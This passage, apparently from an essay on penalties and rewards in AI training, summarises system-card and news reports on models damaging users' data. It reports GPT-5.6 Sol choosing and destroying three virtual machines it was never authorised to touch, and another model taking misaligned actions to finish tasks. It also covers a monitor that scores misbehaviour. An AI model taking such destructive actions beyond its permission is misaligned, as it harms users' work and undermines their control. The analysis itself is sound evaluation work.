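The extra b is the same whatever the model does, so it doesn't affect which behaviour is best. The break-even condition still applies, and b has to exceed whatever the model gains by reverting the edits.

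OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 was trained to avoid overwriting users' data without the extra instructions to be careful that earlier models had been given. OpenAI tested this by planting user changes in the model's workspace. The largest version, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored slightly lower than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, on leaving the changes alone. The two scored the same on a combined measure of finishing the task without overwriting anything.

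The broader results were worse. OpenAI compared the models by having each one continue the beginnings of real internal coding sessions, using simulated tools. A monitor rated misbehaviour from 0 to 4. GPT-5.6 Sol more often reached level 3, which covers actions a user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without permission. It never reached level 4, which requires a broader plan to misbehave. OpenAI says the absolute rates remained low.

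A user authorised GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three virtual machines, which are simulated computers. The model could not find them, so it chose three others without asking and ran a destructive clean-up on those. It later acknowledged that this might have destroyed unsaved work. A test for overwriting a user's edits might not reveal this mistake, just as a penalty for collisions doesn't cover other kinds of harm.

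OpenAI attributes such behaviour to eagerness to finish and a habit of treating anything not clearly forbidden as allowed. It suspects that the increase comes partly from GPT-5.6 Sol's greater persistence. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview was also sometimes willing to take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks, but did not think this significantly raised the risk of very harmful actions.

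Some damage is accidental. The Decoder, a news site, reported that GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files in a handful of cases when it ran with full access and no protective sandbox. It had tried to change the location of a temporary folder and accidentally wiped the user's entire home directory. OpenAI called this an honest mistake. A model that gave great weight to the user's welfare could have made the same mistake if it didn't foresee the loss.

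OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly less likely than the older GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions in realistic browsing and office tasks. These include unauthorised transactions, data loss and excessive access. The two finished models may differ in many ways, so the comparison can't show whether a penalty, a reward for restraint or character training made Astra more careful.
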